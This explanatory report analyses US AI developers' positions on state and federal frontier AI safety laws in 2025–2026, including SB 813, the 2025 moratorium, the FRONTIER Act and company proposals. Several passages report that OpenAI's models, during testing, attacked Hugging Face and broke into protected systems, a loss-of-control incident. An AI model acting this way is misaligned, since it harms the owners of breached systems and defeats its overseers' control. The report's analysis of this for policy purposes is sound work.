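On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills that address the need for competent people to carry out audits required by law. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for certifying independent organisations that assess the risks of AI models. The agency has until January 2028 to certify them. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency.

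Neither law requires a frontier developer to have its models assessed. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Some news coverage credited SB 813 with creating a state safety commission, which was mentioned in the title of an earlier version of the bill.

The California State Assembly analysis of SB 813 lists trade associations among its opponents and AI safety organisations among its supporters. The Assembly passed the bill on 30 August by 67 votes to 6. Anthropic endorsed both bills in August, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. OpenAI followed on 9 September, hours before Newsom signed them. Its support came too late to help the bills pass the legislature, but could still have reassured the governor.

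In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced the endorsements and support for two other California bills, one on children's use of chatbots and one on screening synthetic DNA orders. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. He still preferred federal rules on independent assessment, which could set common standards for assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information.

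### xAI's lawsuit in Colorado

xAI fought a state AI law in court. Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was mainly about discrimination and had little to do with catastrophic risk. It required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department brought a parallel challenge. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May 2026, before its main duties took effect.

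A lawsuit is clearer evidence of opposition than a letter asking for amendments, because the company is trying to stop the state from enforcing the law. But xAI's lawsuit is weak evidence of what the company wants from frontier safety rules. Musk had endorsed SB 1047 in 2024, and he could consistently want the state to guard against mass casualties while objecting to rules on biased decisions. xAI was an ordinary corporation at both times, so a change in its charter cannot explain the difference.

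### Why Anthropic and OpenAI came to agree

| Bill | Main provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposite sides** | | | | |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shield from liability for catastrophes | Opposed it in April 2026 | Supported it in April 2026; rejected the shield in May | Never came to a vote |
| **Both in support** | | | | |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Critical in June 2025; supportive in December | Supportive in December 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 |
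| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Supported it during its passage | Endorsed it in May 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 |
| California SB 813 | State certification of independent assessors | Endorsed it in August 2026 | Endorsed it on 9 September 2026 | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Register and standards for AI auditors | Endorsed it in August 2026 | Endorsed it on 9 September 2026 | Signed 9 September 2026 |

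The companies agreed partly because some of the bills were weaker. Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble a law that both companies already had to obey, and the two California bills put most of their duties on assessors, auditors and the state. This doesn't explain the agreement on SB 315, which is stricter than SB 53 as enacted. If OpenAI had only wanted the weakest law it could get, it would have asked Illinois to leave out the audits.

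A change in OpenAI's views explains its September proposals better than its May endorsement of SB 315. The endorsement came two months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted it. OpenAI's later proposals were more demanding, and by September Lehane was calling for mandatory national rules and for common standards on when development should slow or stop.

Lehane gave the most convincing explanation for OpenAI's support in Illinois. He calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws that become a national standard in practice and a model that Congress can later adopt. Congress had not passed the federal law that OpenAI preferred, and Lehane told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway, so the remaining question was what kind of regulation they would choose. He took the idea from data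 privacy, where technology lobbyists had won near-identical laws in many states. Privacy campaigners widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations.

The strategy allows for some strict rules as long as states copy one another. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, written nine days after Pritzker signed SB 315, Lehane (2026) listed independent audits, published frameworks and incident reports among the elements that every state should adopt. His list did not include new liability, and he warned that adding much more to it risked "policy creep". He wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI has invested in the plan. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that the company had hired state policy staff from Amazon and Meta.

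Anthropic also wants Congress to learn from the states. Fernandez hoped that other states and the federal government would "build on" the Illinois law, whereas Lehane in July wanted states to pass laws that "mirror one another". A state that added a stricter duty would follow Fernandez's advice but, depending on the duty, go against Lehane's. Their positions were closer by September, when Lehane wrote that harmonisation should not freeze requirements and that OpenAI supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill.

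## The proposed ban on state AI laws and the executive order of 2025

While legislators in New York and California worked on the RAISE Act and SB 53, Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package, with a ten-year moratorium that would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Hung (2026) points out that the moratorium would have covered all such laws, even those that did not conflict with federal law. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 of these laws, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI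 Preemption* (2025).

The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Therefore, a developer that opposed state regulation only because it wanted federal regulation had little reason to support the bill.

### The moratorium and the broadband money

Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But Senate rules keep out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes how Senator Ted Cruz got around this rule by tying the moratorium to federal money. States that kept enforcing AI laws would lose access to $500 million in new funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which extends internet access to poorly served areas. A state that took any of the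 new money and then broke the moratorium would also risk its share of the program's existing $42.5 billion.

This put much more pressure on some states than on others. Montana and New York stood to receive similar total amounts from the program, but Montana's share equaled 22% of its state budget and New York's only 0.3%. New York could have turned down the new money and kept the RAISE Act. The Senate version therefore threatened frontier safety laws less than the House version, which gave states no choice.

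Shortly before the vote, the sponsors shortened the ban to five years. They also tried to exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's safety online and the use of people's likenesses, though a new clause against any "undue or disproportionate burden" would have left those laws open to lawsuits. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the whole provision. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed it, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). The 99 must have included nearly all of the ban's supporters, who had evidently given it up, so the margin overstates the opposition.

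### What the developers asked for in March

Reports on this episode often don't distinguish between asking Congress for a national standard, asking it to preempt state laws, and backing the moratorium. The moratorium would have displaced state laws immediately and left any federal rules for later.

The developers had said what they wanted before the moratorium existed, when the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. In its submission of 13 March, OpenAI (2025) listed preemption first among its proposals. Chris Lehane, who signed it, suggested that companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", sharing what they knew about risks and testing models at federal sites. In return, they would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as SB 1047. He argued that state laws could help China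 because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.

Lehane's request was narrower than the moratorium, which also covered deepfakes and hiring software. But it would have let a company avoid binding state duties by joining a voluntary federal programme. He proposed much the same arrangement to Governor Newsom five months later.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked for "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models" and a "unified national framework" focused on national security. Google did not say what the framework should require of developers. But it argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers, as Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted, so it probably wanted a fairly lenient framework.

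Meta devoted most of its submission to defending open-weight models. According to Obsolete, it also asked for preemption of state laws that conflict with "the Administration's pro-innovation agenda". Read literally, that request would have state laws give way to a policy agenda even where Congress had enacted no statute.

Amazon complained about a growing patchwork of rules but did not explicitly ask for preemption, and Microsoft did not mention preemption. Microsoft supported laws against deepfake fraud, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*. The moratorium would have suspended state laws of that kind.

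Anthropic did not mention preemption either. Anthropic (2025) concentrated on government testing, export controls on chips, and electricity. It said that developers "should be required" to test their systems for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks appeared, whereas OpenAI's proposal for testing was voluntary. (TechNet, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, suggested a moratorium on state frontier laws until national standards existed.)

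The submissions' vocabulary does not reflect these differences. Platformer found the word "safety" once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and nowhere in Meta's. In Anthropic's, it appeared only in references to the federal AI Safety Institute. All four companies were writing to an administration whose vice-president had just dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

### Amodei's article and the debate in the Senate

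On 5 June 2025, while the bill was before the Senate, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an article against the moratorium in The New York Times. He called it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that could change the world within two years (Field, 2025, *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*). He said he understood the motives behind it, but warned that it would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". He instead proposed a federal law requiring leading developers to publish how they planned to test for and reduce catastrophic risks, and to explain what they had done before release to make their models safe.

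Amodei objected to preemption without a federal plan, not to all preemption. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, from July, Anthropic likewise preferred a single national standard but opposed stopping states from acting "if the federal government fails to act". Anthropic repeated its preference for federal rules when it endorsed SB 53. This was consistent with Amodei's request for a federal standard in June, although the Future of Life Institute recorded it as a departure from the company's earlier stance.

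Amodei took a political risk with the article because the House had passed the ban, the administration's AI adviser David Sacks supported it, and Anthropic sold its models to federal agencies. The law he proposed instead would have burdened the company much less, because Anthropic already published most of what he wanted it to require.

OpenAI took the other side, though less directly than some reports suggest. Field wrote that OpenAI had lobbied publicly for a moratorium, but the company's March submission had asked for something narrower. During the Senate debate, Lehane supported preemption in a LinkedIn post. Chief executive Sam Altman told a podcast audience that some regulation was still needed but that a patchwork across the states "would probably be a real mess". In the remarks Obsolete reported, neither man complained that the bill lacked federal rules.

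The ordinary corporations were quieter. Google, Microsoft and Meta did not respond to Field's questions in early June. Later that month, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) described the ban as a top priority for Meta and said that companies had mostly left the lobbying to trade associations. It quoted Microsoft's Fred Humphries warning against "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security", which is an argument for uniform rules but does not endorse banning state laws without rules to replace them.

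Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that a lobbyist working for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for the ban. An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the big companies all wanted it but feared looking greedy. But an unnamed consultant to the ban's opponents called the lobbying by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic "pretty tame". The Financial Times report is the best evidence of what Google, Microsoft and Amazon wanted, but it doesn't show how hard each one lobbied.

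### The patchwork argument and the reply

The strongest argument for preemption is based on how developers sell AI. A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily make a different version for each state. If a large state sets strict rules, the developer will often follow them everywhere, so people in the other 49 states live under a law they had no vote on. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) cites critics who call this the "California effect".

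If several states pass AI laws, developers must satisfy each state's definitions, deadlines and regulators, even where the laws have the same purpose. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that supported the moratorium, pointed to 57 definitions of AI in state legislation. Google can more easily pay lawyers to work through all of these than a start-up can. Huddleston (2025), in comments for the Cato Institute, suggested that states regulate matters within their borders, such as police use of AI, and leave effects on interstate business to Congress. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which campaigned against the moratorium, accepted that preemption could in principle give developers consistent rules and simplify compliance.

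Estimates of the cost are much less convincing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. The figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

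Opponents reply that the patchwork of state laws is smaller than the 781 bills cited in Lehane's submission suggest, because most bills fail. By June 2025, legislators had introduced more than 1,000 pieces of AI legislation that year and adopted just over 75, none of which was a frontier safety law like SB 53.

State laws can also differ without conflicting. For example, California's privacy law lets people have their data deleted, but it makes an exception for data that another law requires a company to keep, such as the hiring data covered by Colorado's AI law. Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for state laws that required mutually exclusive things, and Chilson cited his 57 definitions but gave no example. Emily Peterson-Cassin of Demand Progress, an activist group, said in TechCrunch's *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* that companies comply with different state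 regulations all the time.

These replies deal well with the claim that state laws contradict one another, but they don't answer the complaint about California. If a company follows the strictest law everywhere, one state still decides for the rest.

The complaint about California is an argument for replacing many rules with one, but the moratorium would have replaced them with none. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who championed the ban in the House, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". Its supporters could answer that a pause would give Congress time to write the rules. Senator Wiener had already given a reason to doubt that Congress would do so. California passed a privacy law in 2018 despite the same warnings about a patchwork, he noted, and six years later Congress still had not passed a national one. He blamed companies that ask for federal rules and then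 lobby against them. A moratorium would also have removed those companies' main reason to want Congress to act.

The patchwork argument has weakened for frontier safety because the later California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar. Where their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, a developer can comply with them all by meeting the shortest.

### The defence bill and the executive order

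The campaign resumed within weeks of the Senate vote. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported in August that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation. In November, supporters tried to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation.

Doris Matsui and dozens of other House members objected to the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in a letter to congressional leaders on 26 November. To show that leading companies accepted SB 53, they cited Anthropic's endorsement and quoted praise from OpenAI and Meta, even though those two companies wanted preemption. Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026).

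President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving BEAD money meant for purposes other than building networks. This revived the link between AI laws and broadband funding that the Senate had rejected in July.

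The order cannot repeal a state law. Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote to his submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The task force has to persuade a court that a particular state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law, and developers have to obey the state law until the task force succeeds. The order also created no national standard, which the White House left to a legislative framework in March 2026.

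Developers' views of the order are harder to establish than their views of the moratorium. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it later that month, so neither seemed to be relying on the order to get rid of state laws. xAI's lawsuit in Colorado fits the order's aims but did not concern frontier safety rules. There is no comparable evidence for Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon. Their wish for preemption doesn't show that they supported the order, since a company can want Congress to displace state laws and still doubt that lawsuits will give it stable rules.

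### Who wanted preemption without federal rules

The public evidence that AI developers supported preemption in 2025 even without an adequate federal framework is much stronger for some companies than for others. A common summary of that year is that every major developer except Anthropic did so.

| Developer | National standard | Preemption | The moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wanted binding transparency rules | Opposed it if the federal government failed to act | Opposed it publicly |
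| OpenAI | Proposed a voluntary federal partnership | Asked for it on frontier model security | Argued for preemption during the debate |
| Meta | No clear request | Asked for it where state laws conflicted with the administration's agenda | A top priority, according to press reports |
| Google | Asked for one without giving its contents | Asked for it on frontier models | Publicly quiet; reportedly lobbied for it |
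| Microsoft | Objected to 50 conflicting approaches | Did not raise it in March | No explicit endorsement; reportedly lobbied for it |
| Amazon | Complained of a patchwork | Did not explicitly ask for it in March | Publicly quiet; reportedly lobbied for it |
| xAI | No known request | No public stance | No public stance |

The summary is right about Meta. It is also right about OpenAI if an adequate framework has to be binding, because OpenAI asked for a voluntary one. For Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the summary relies on reports of private lobbying, and Google at least asked for a national framework along with preemption. The summary doesn't fit xAI, since the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no public stance on preemption.

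Anthropic and OpenAI both have a mission in their charters, which should have led them to oppose the moratorium. Yet OpenAI, which a nonprofit still controlled in June 2025, took a position closer to Meta's than to Anthropic's. Anthropic's opposition is better evidence of a real difference between the companies than its later endorsement of SB 53, because it defended the states' power to pass laws it might not like. For example, in the same month as Amodei's article, Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised the RAISE Act, which the House version of the moratorium would have blocked.

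## Federal safety rules proposed in 2026

Supporters of the 2025 moratorium had offered no federal safety rules in place of the state laws they wanted to block. In 2026, members of Congress began to propose such rules, and developers had to decide which ones they would accept and whether federal rules should replace state laws or add to them.

The White House moved first, publishing a legislative framework on 20 March in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reported. A developer could welcome that phrase without agreeing to any particular duty. Matt Schruers, the head of the trade association CCIA, praised the framework's urgency the same day and warned that "an overly restrictive approach" might face a legal challenge.

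In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that the company says found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security on 1 June, and by July officials were working on a system to test the most capable models' cyber abilities. Within ten days of the order, OpenAI, two members of Congress and Anthropic had each published a plan for federal law.

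### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had championed the moratorium in the House, released a 269-page discussion draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Unlike the moratorium, the draft combined preemption with duties for developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have given CAISI, the federal testing body, a basis in law and $300 million over three years.

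In exchange, the proposal would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people used a model after its release. For example, a state could have punished an employer for using a biased hiring tool but could not have told the tool's developer how to train it.

The freeze would have reached well beyond catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Trahan's office named two California laws the freeze would have affected, one requiring developers to summarise their training data and the other about watermarks on AI-generated content. The audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years too, so if Congress did not renew them, developers would have gone back to state rules alone.

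*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), among the draft's supporters. Critics of its preemption clause included Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. The Democrats who led a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Bullock thought that the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that the harm from its preemption clause would outweigh the framework's benefits.

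### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), two days before the draft. In the plan it asked for mandatory rules, whereas in March 2025 it had asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

Developers would publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire an independent auditor every year. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before public release. Certified outside assessors would periodically examine matters that pre-release tests could miss, such as a company's internal use of its models and its progress towards self-improving AI systems.

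OpenAI did not want CAISI to have the power to block a release. Under the company's blueprint, the agency would test a model and recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release it and would then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, treats the lack of this power as the central question about the plan.

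There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's design, because a new agency could make poor decisions about a technology it is still learning to test, or delay useful products for months. But publicity is a weak safeguard against a company determined to release a dangerous model, particularly if a competitor is about to release one too.

OpenAI wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks once the federal framework was in place. States would keep their powers over other subjects, such as children's safety. Three weeks after it disowned the Illinois liability shield, the company also wrote that liability rules should not give developers "blanket safe harbors".

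### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

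Every six months, each developer would publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including any substantially riskier ones it used only internally. An independent evaluator would see the full report, get access to the company's best models, and publish a review saying whether it agreed. The developer could stop the evaluator from disclosing confidential information but generally not from criticising the company. Fines would rise with repeated violations and the developer's global revenue.

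Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to "block or deter" the release of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It left open how this would work. In one version, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use. The agency could act only on specific grounds, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and might have to persuade a court first. Anthropic added that lawmakers could start with lighter measures.

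This was a large change from July 2024, when Anthropic asked California's legislators to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred. It had also asked them to leave contractors out of SB 1047's whistleblower protections, but now it proposed to include them. Anthropic justified the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential* by saying that AI was advancing too quickly for transparency alone to be enough.

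Anthropic would accept federal preemption of state laws only if Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Even then, it wanted the federal law to displace only state rules on the particular functions that the law covered. Anthropic also held that complying with the federal law should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

Anthropic's proposal could have hurt its own business more than its endorsement of SB 53 could. A power to block dangerous models would apply to Mythos and its successors, and fines tied to global revenue could far exceed California's $1 million. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (The Star, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026), so investor pressure does not explain its timing well. However, a proposal poses little risk to a company until someone turns it into a bill that might pass, and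 Anthropic had fallen out with President Trump earlier in the year. It could therefore ask for strict rules in June without much risk that Congress would soon impose them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills and rewrote the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create three tiers of developer:

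| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
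| Very large | Over the past three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The middle tier would cover some companies that are exempt from the main duties in SB 53. A developer with $100 million in revenue over three years would be well below California's threshold, but the federal bill would require it to have a framework and an auditor if it had spent $1 billion on AI. This would partly address the complaint from SB 53's opponents that it left out small companies with powerful models.

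A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets each company decide what its own framework requires. For the largest developers, a federally licensed "independent verification organization" would report at least every six months on whether each company's framework and safeguards were good enough. An auditor in Illinois only has to check that a company follows the framework it wrote. The federal verifier would also examine a company's internal use of its models.

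Under the bill, a developer's safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which is a debatable standard. A verifier who expected a model to cure several diseases could tolerate a good deal of danger, even though the people exposed to it might not be the ones who got the cures. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommended changes. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting them, although the Under Secretary could write rules on when a company must correct a fault.

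Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt. This rule would probably have required OpenAI to report its models' July attack on Hugging Face. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's June proposal would have required a report. OpenAI's blueprint covered incidents involving deployed models, and these models were still in testing. Anthropic's framework counted loss of control only if it caused death or injury, and allowed 15 days for the report.

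The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to stop or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days and, in urgent cases, take effect without warning. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

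This section would also give developers some protection, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that feared an improvised order from the White House might prefer a written procedure that ends with review by judges.

### Section 9(b) and state law

Under section 9(b), no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, having outsiders audit that work, and reporting safety incidents. States could still protect children, enforce general laws such as those on fraud, and regulate the businesses that use AI. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

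Section 9(b) is much narrower than the freeze in the June draft, and it resembles Anthropic's idea of displacing state law only for the functions that a federal law covered. But it has no expiry date, whereas the freeze would have ended after three years. It would also take effect before most of the federal duties, which would not apply to developers until at least a year after the bill became law. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

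The word "new" could be read to exempt existing state laws, but Saxena reported that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Government test before release; annual audit; periodic assessments | Independent evaluator publishes a review of the company's risk report | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers |
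| Power to stop a model | None | Yes, in one of several forms | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees | Protects employees and contractors | No protection from retaliation |
| State laws on the same risks | Displaced once a federal framework exists | Stand unless the federal law is at least as strong | Displaced in three areas |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill's preemption clause and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers. Other critics of the June draft came to support the bill. Bullock, who had called that draft "net-negative", called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction".

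### What developers said about the bills

Bullock's praise appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of supportive comments from researchers and advocacy groups that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published five days after the bill was introduced. No AI developer is quoted in it, so the sponsors could not point to one that was willing to endorse the bill straight away. This doesn't show that developers opposed the bill, since a company may decline to be quoted while it negotiates over the text.

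OpenAI came closest. On 15 July, when only the draft was public, Lehane called the sponsors' work "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were "thoughtful and worthy of support". He did not say which ones or comment on the three-year freeze. He repeated that the federal government should lead testing of advanced models and that developers should face audits, incident reporting and security standards.

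Anthropic's June terms suggest how it would view the FRONTIER Act. The bill goes further than those terms on incident reports and lets the government intervene during a model's development. It falls short of them on whistleblowers and on fines, which it does not tie to revenue, and its computing threshold is ten times higher. Anthropic said it would accept preemption only if the federal law met or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. Read strictly, that condition rules out section 9(b) as introduced. Anthropic might have settled for less in negotiations, since companies often publish terms that they expect to negotiate.

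None of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI is known to have commented on either text in its own name. Trade associations' statements give only a rough idea of what these companies wanted. ITI, whose members include Google and OpenAI, supported the June draft. TechNet, responding to the FRONTIER Act, said that America needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks and called the June draft "a constructive starting point".

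Anthropic's case shows why a trade group's position is weak evidence of a member's views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic left ITI in September over the group's opposition to bills on chip exports, and that the company had split from OpenAI and Google on safety legislation. ITI's support for the June draft did not reflect Anthropic's terms for preemption.

### OpenAI's September call and the voluntary promises

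On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. Lehane wrote that the rules should depend on what a model can do and apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable models. They would include common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and shared measures of progress towards self-improving AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* compared the plan to European rules that the EU had just agreed to weaken.

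Lehane also went beyond the June blueprint. He repeated the call for monitoring that OpenAI had made in California in August, and wanted developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems a model broke into during development or testing. That duty would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

He wrote that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acted, and this time he did not ask for preemption. But he referred readers to the June blueprint, in which OpenAI had asked for preemption, so he had probably changed the emphasis more than the position.

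Lehane said several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and that OpenAI expected "to support legislation that materially raises the safety bar", but he did not name any. H.R. 9925 had been public for nearly seven weeks and contained most of what he asked for, along with an emergency power that OpenAI had not proposed. An endorsement would have shown legislators that OpenAI accepted that power. His statement is still a real change from 2025, because OpenAI will find it harder to oppose a strong federal bill after asking for one.

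Companies also made promises outside any bill. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" as companies. Dario Amodei wrote about the subject in a September essay, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg replied. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. None of these was a position on a bill, and a company could keep every promise in the accord while lobbying against the FRONTIER Act.

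Voluntary promises can weaken the case for a law if legislators conclude that the companies are already dealing with the problem. Lehane addressed this on 9 September, writing that industry standards would "complement—not replace" mandatory federal rules. That statement commits OpenAI to more than signing a voluntary accord does, but the company can still decide which mandatory rules it finds acceptable.

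### Trahan's revision

The FRONTIER Act made little progress that autumn. In September it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. They disagreed mainly over what would happen to state law.

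Trahan changed her position on state laws after Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. She had promised developers "a single, clear national standard" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). On 19 November she released a summary of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would turn section 9(b) into a floor, so that more protective state laws would still apply.

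If the revised bill keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, it would replace California's 15-day deadline, and New York's 72-hour deadline would not change. A state could still require reports within 24 hours, which the July version would have forbidden.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. OpenAI had asked in June for outside assessment of recursive self-improvement.

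But the floor would not give OpenAI the "single national framework" that its blueprint sought in return for strong duties. Developers would take on the federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state law. OpenAI could accept this if it meant what Lehane wrote in September about supporting bills it would not have designed. A floor suits Anthropic better, because its main condition was that Congress should not replace strong state laws with a weaker federal one. As of 29 November, Trahan had released only the summary, so developers did not yet have a full text to support or oppose.

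## Signing or refusing the EU Code of Practice

Developers that sell AI models in Europe already have the kind of binding duties that Congress was still debating in 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, whatever their legal form. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published three weeks earlier, offers them a voluntary, standard way to prove that they comply. Providers that refuse to sign it must still obey the Act.

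### What the code contains

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to write the code. The European Commission reported more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. Developers lobbied hard over the drafts.

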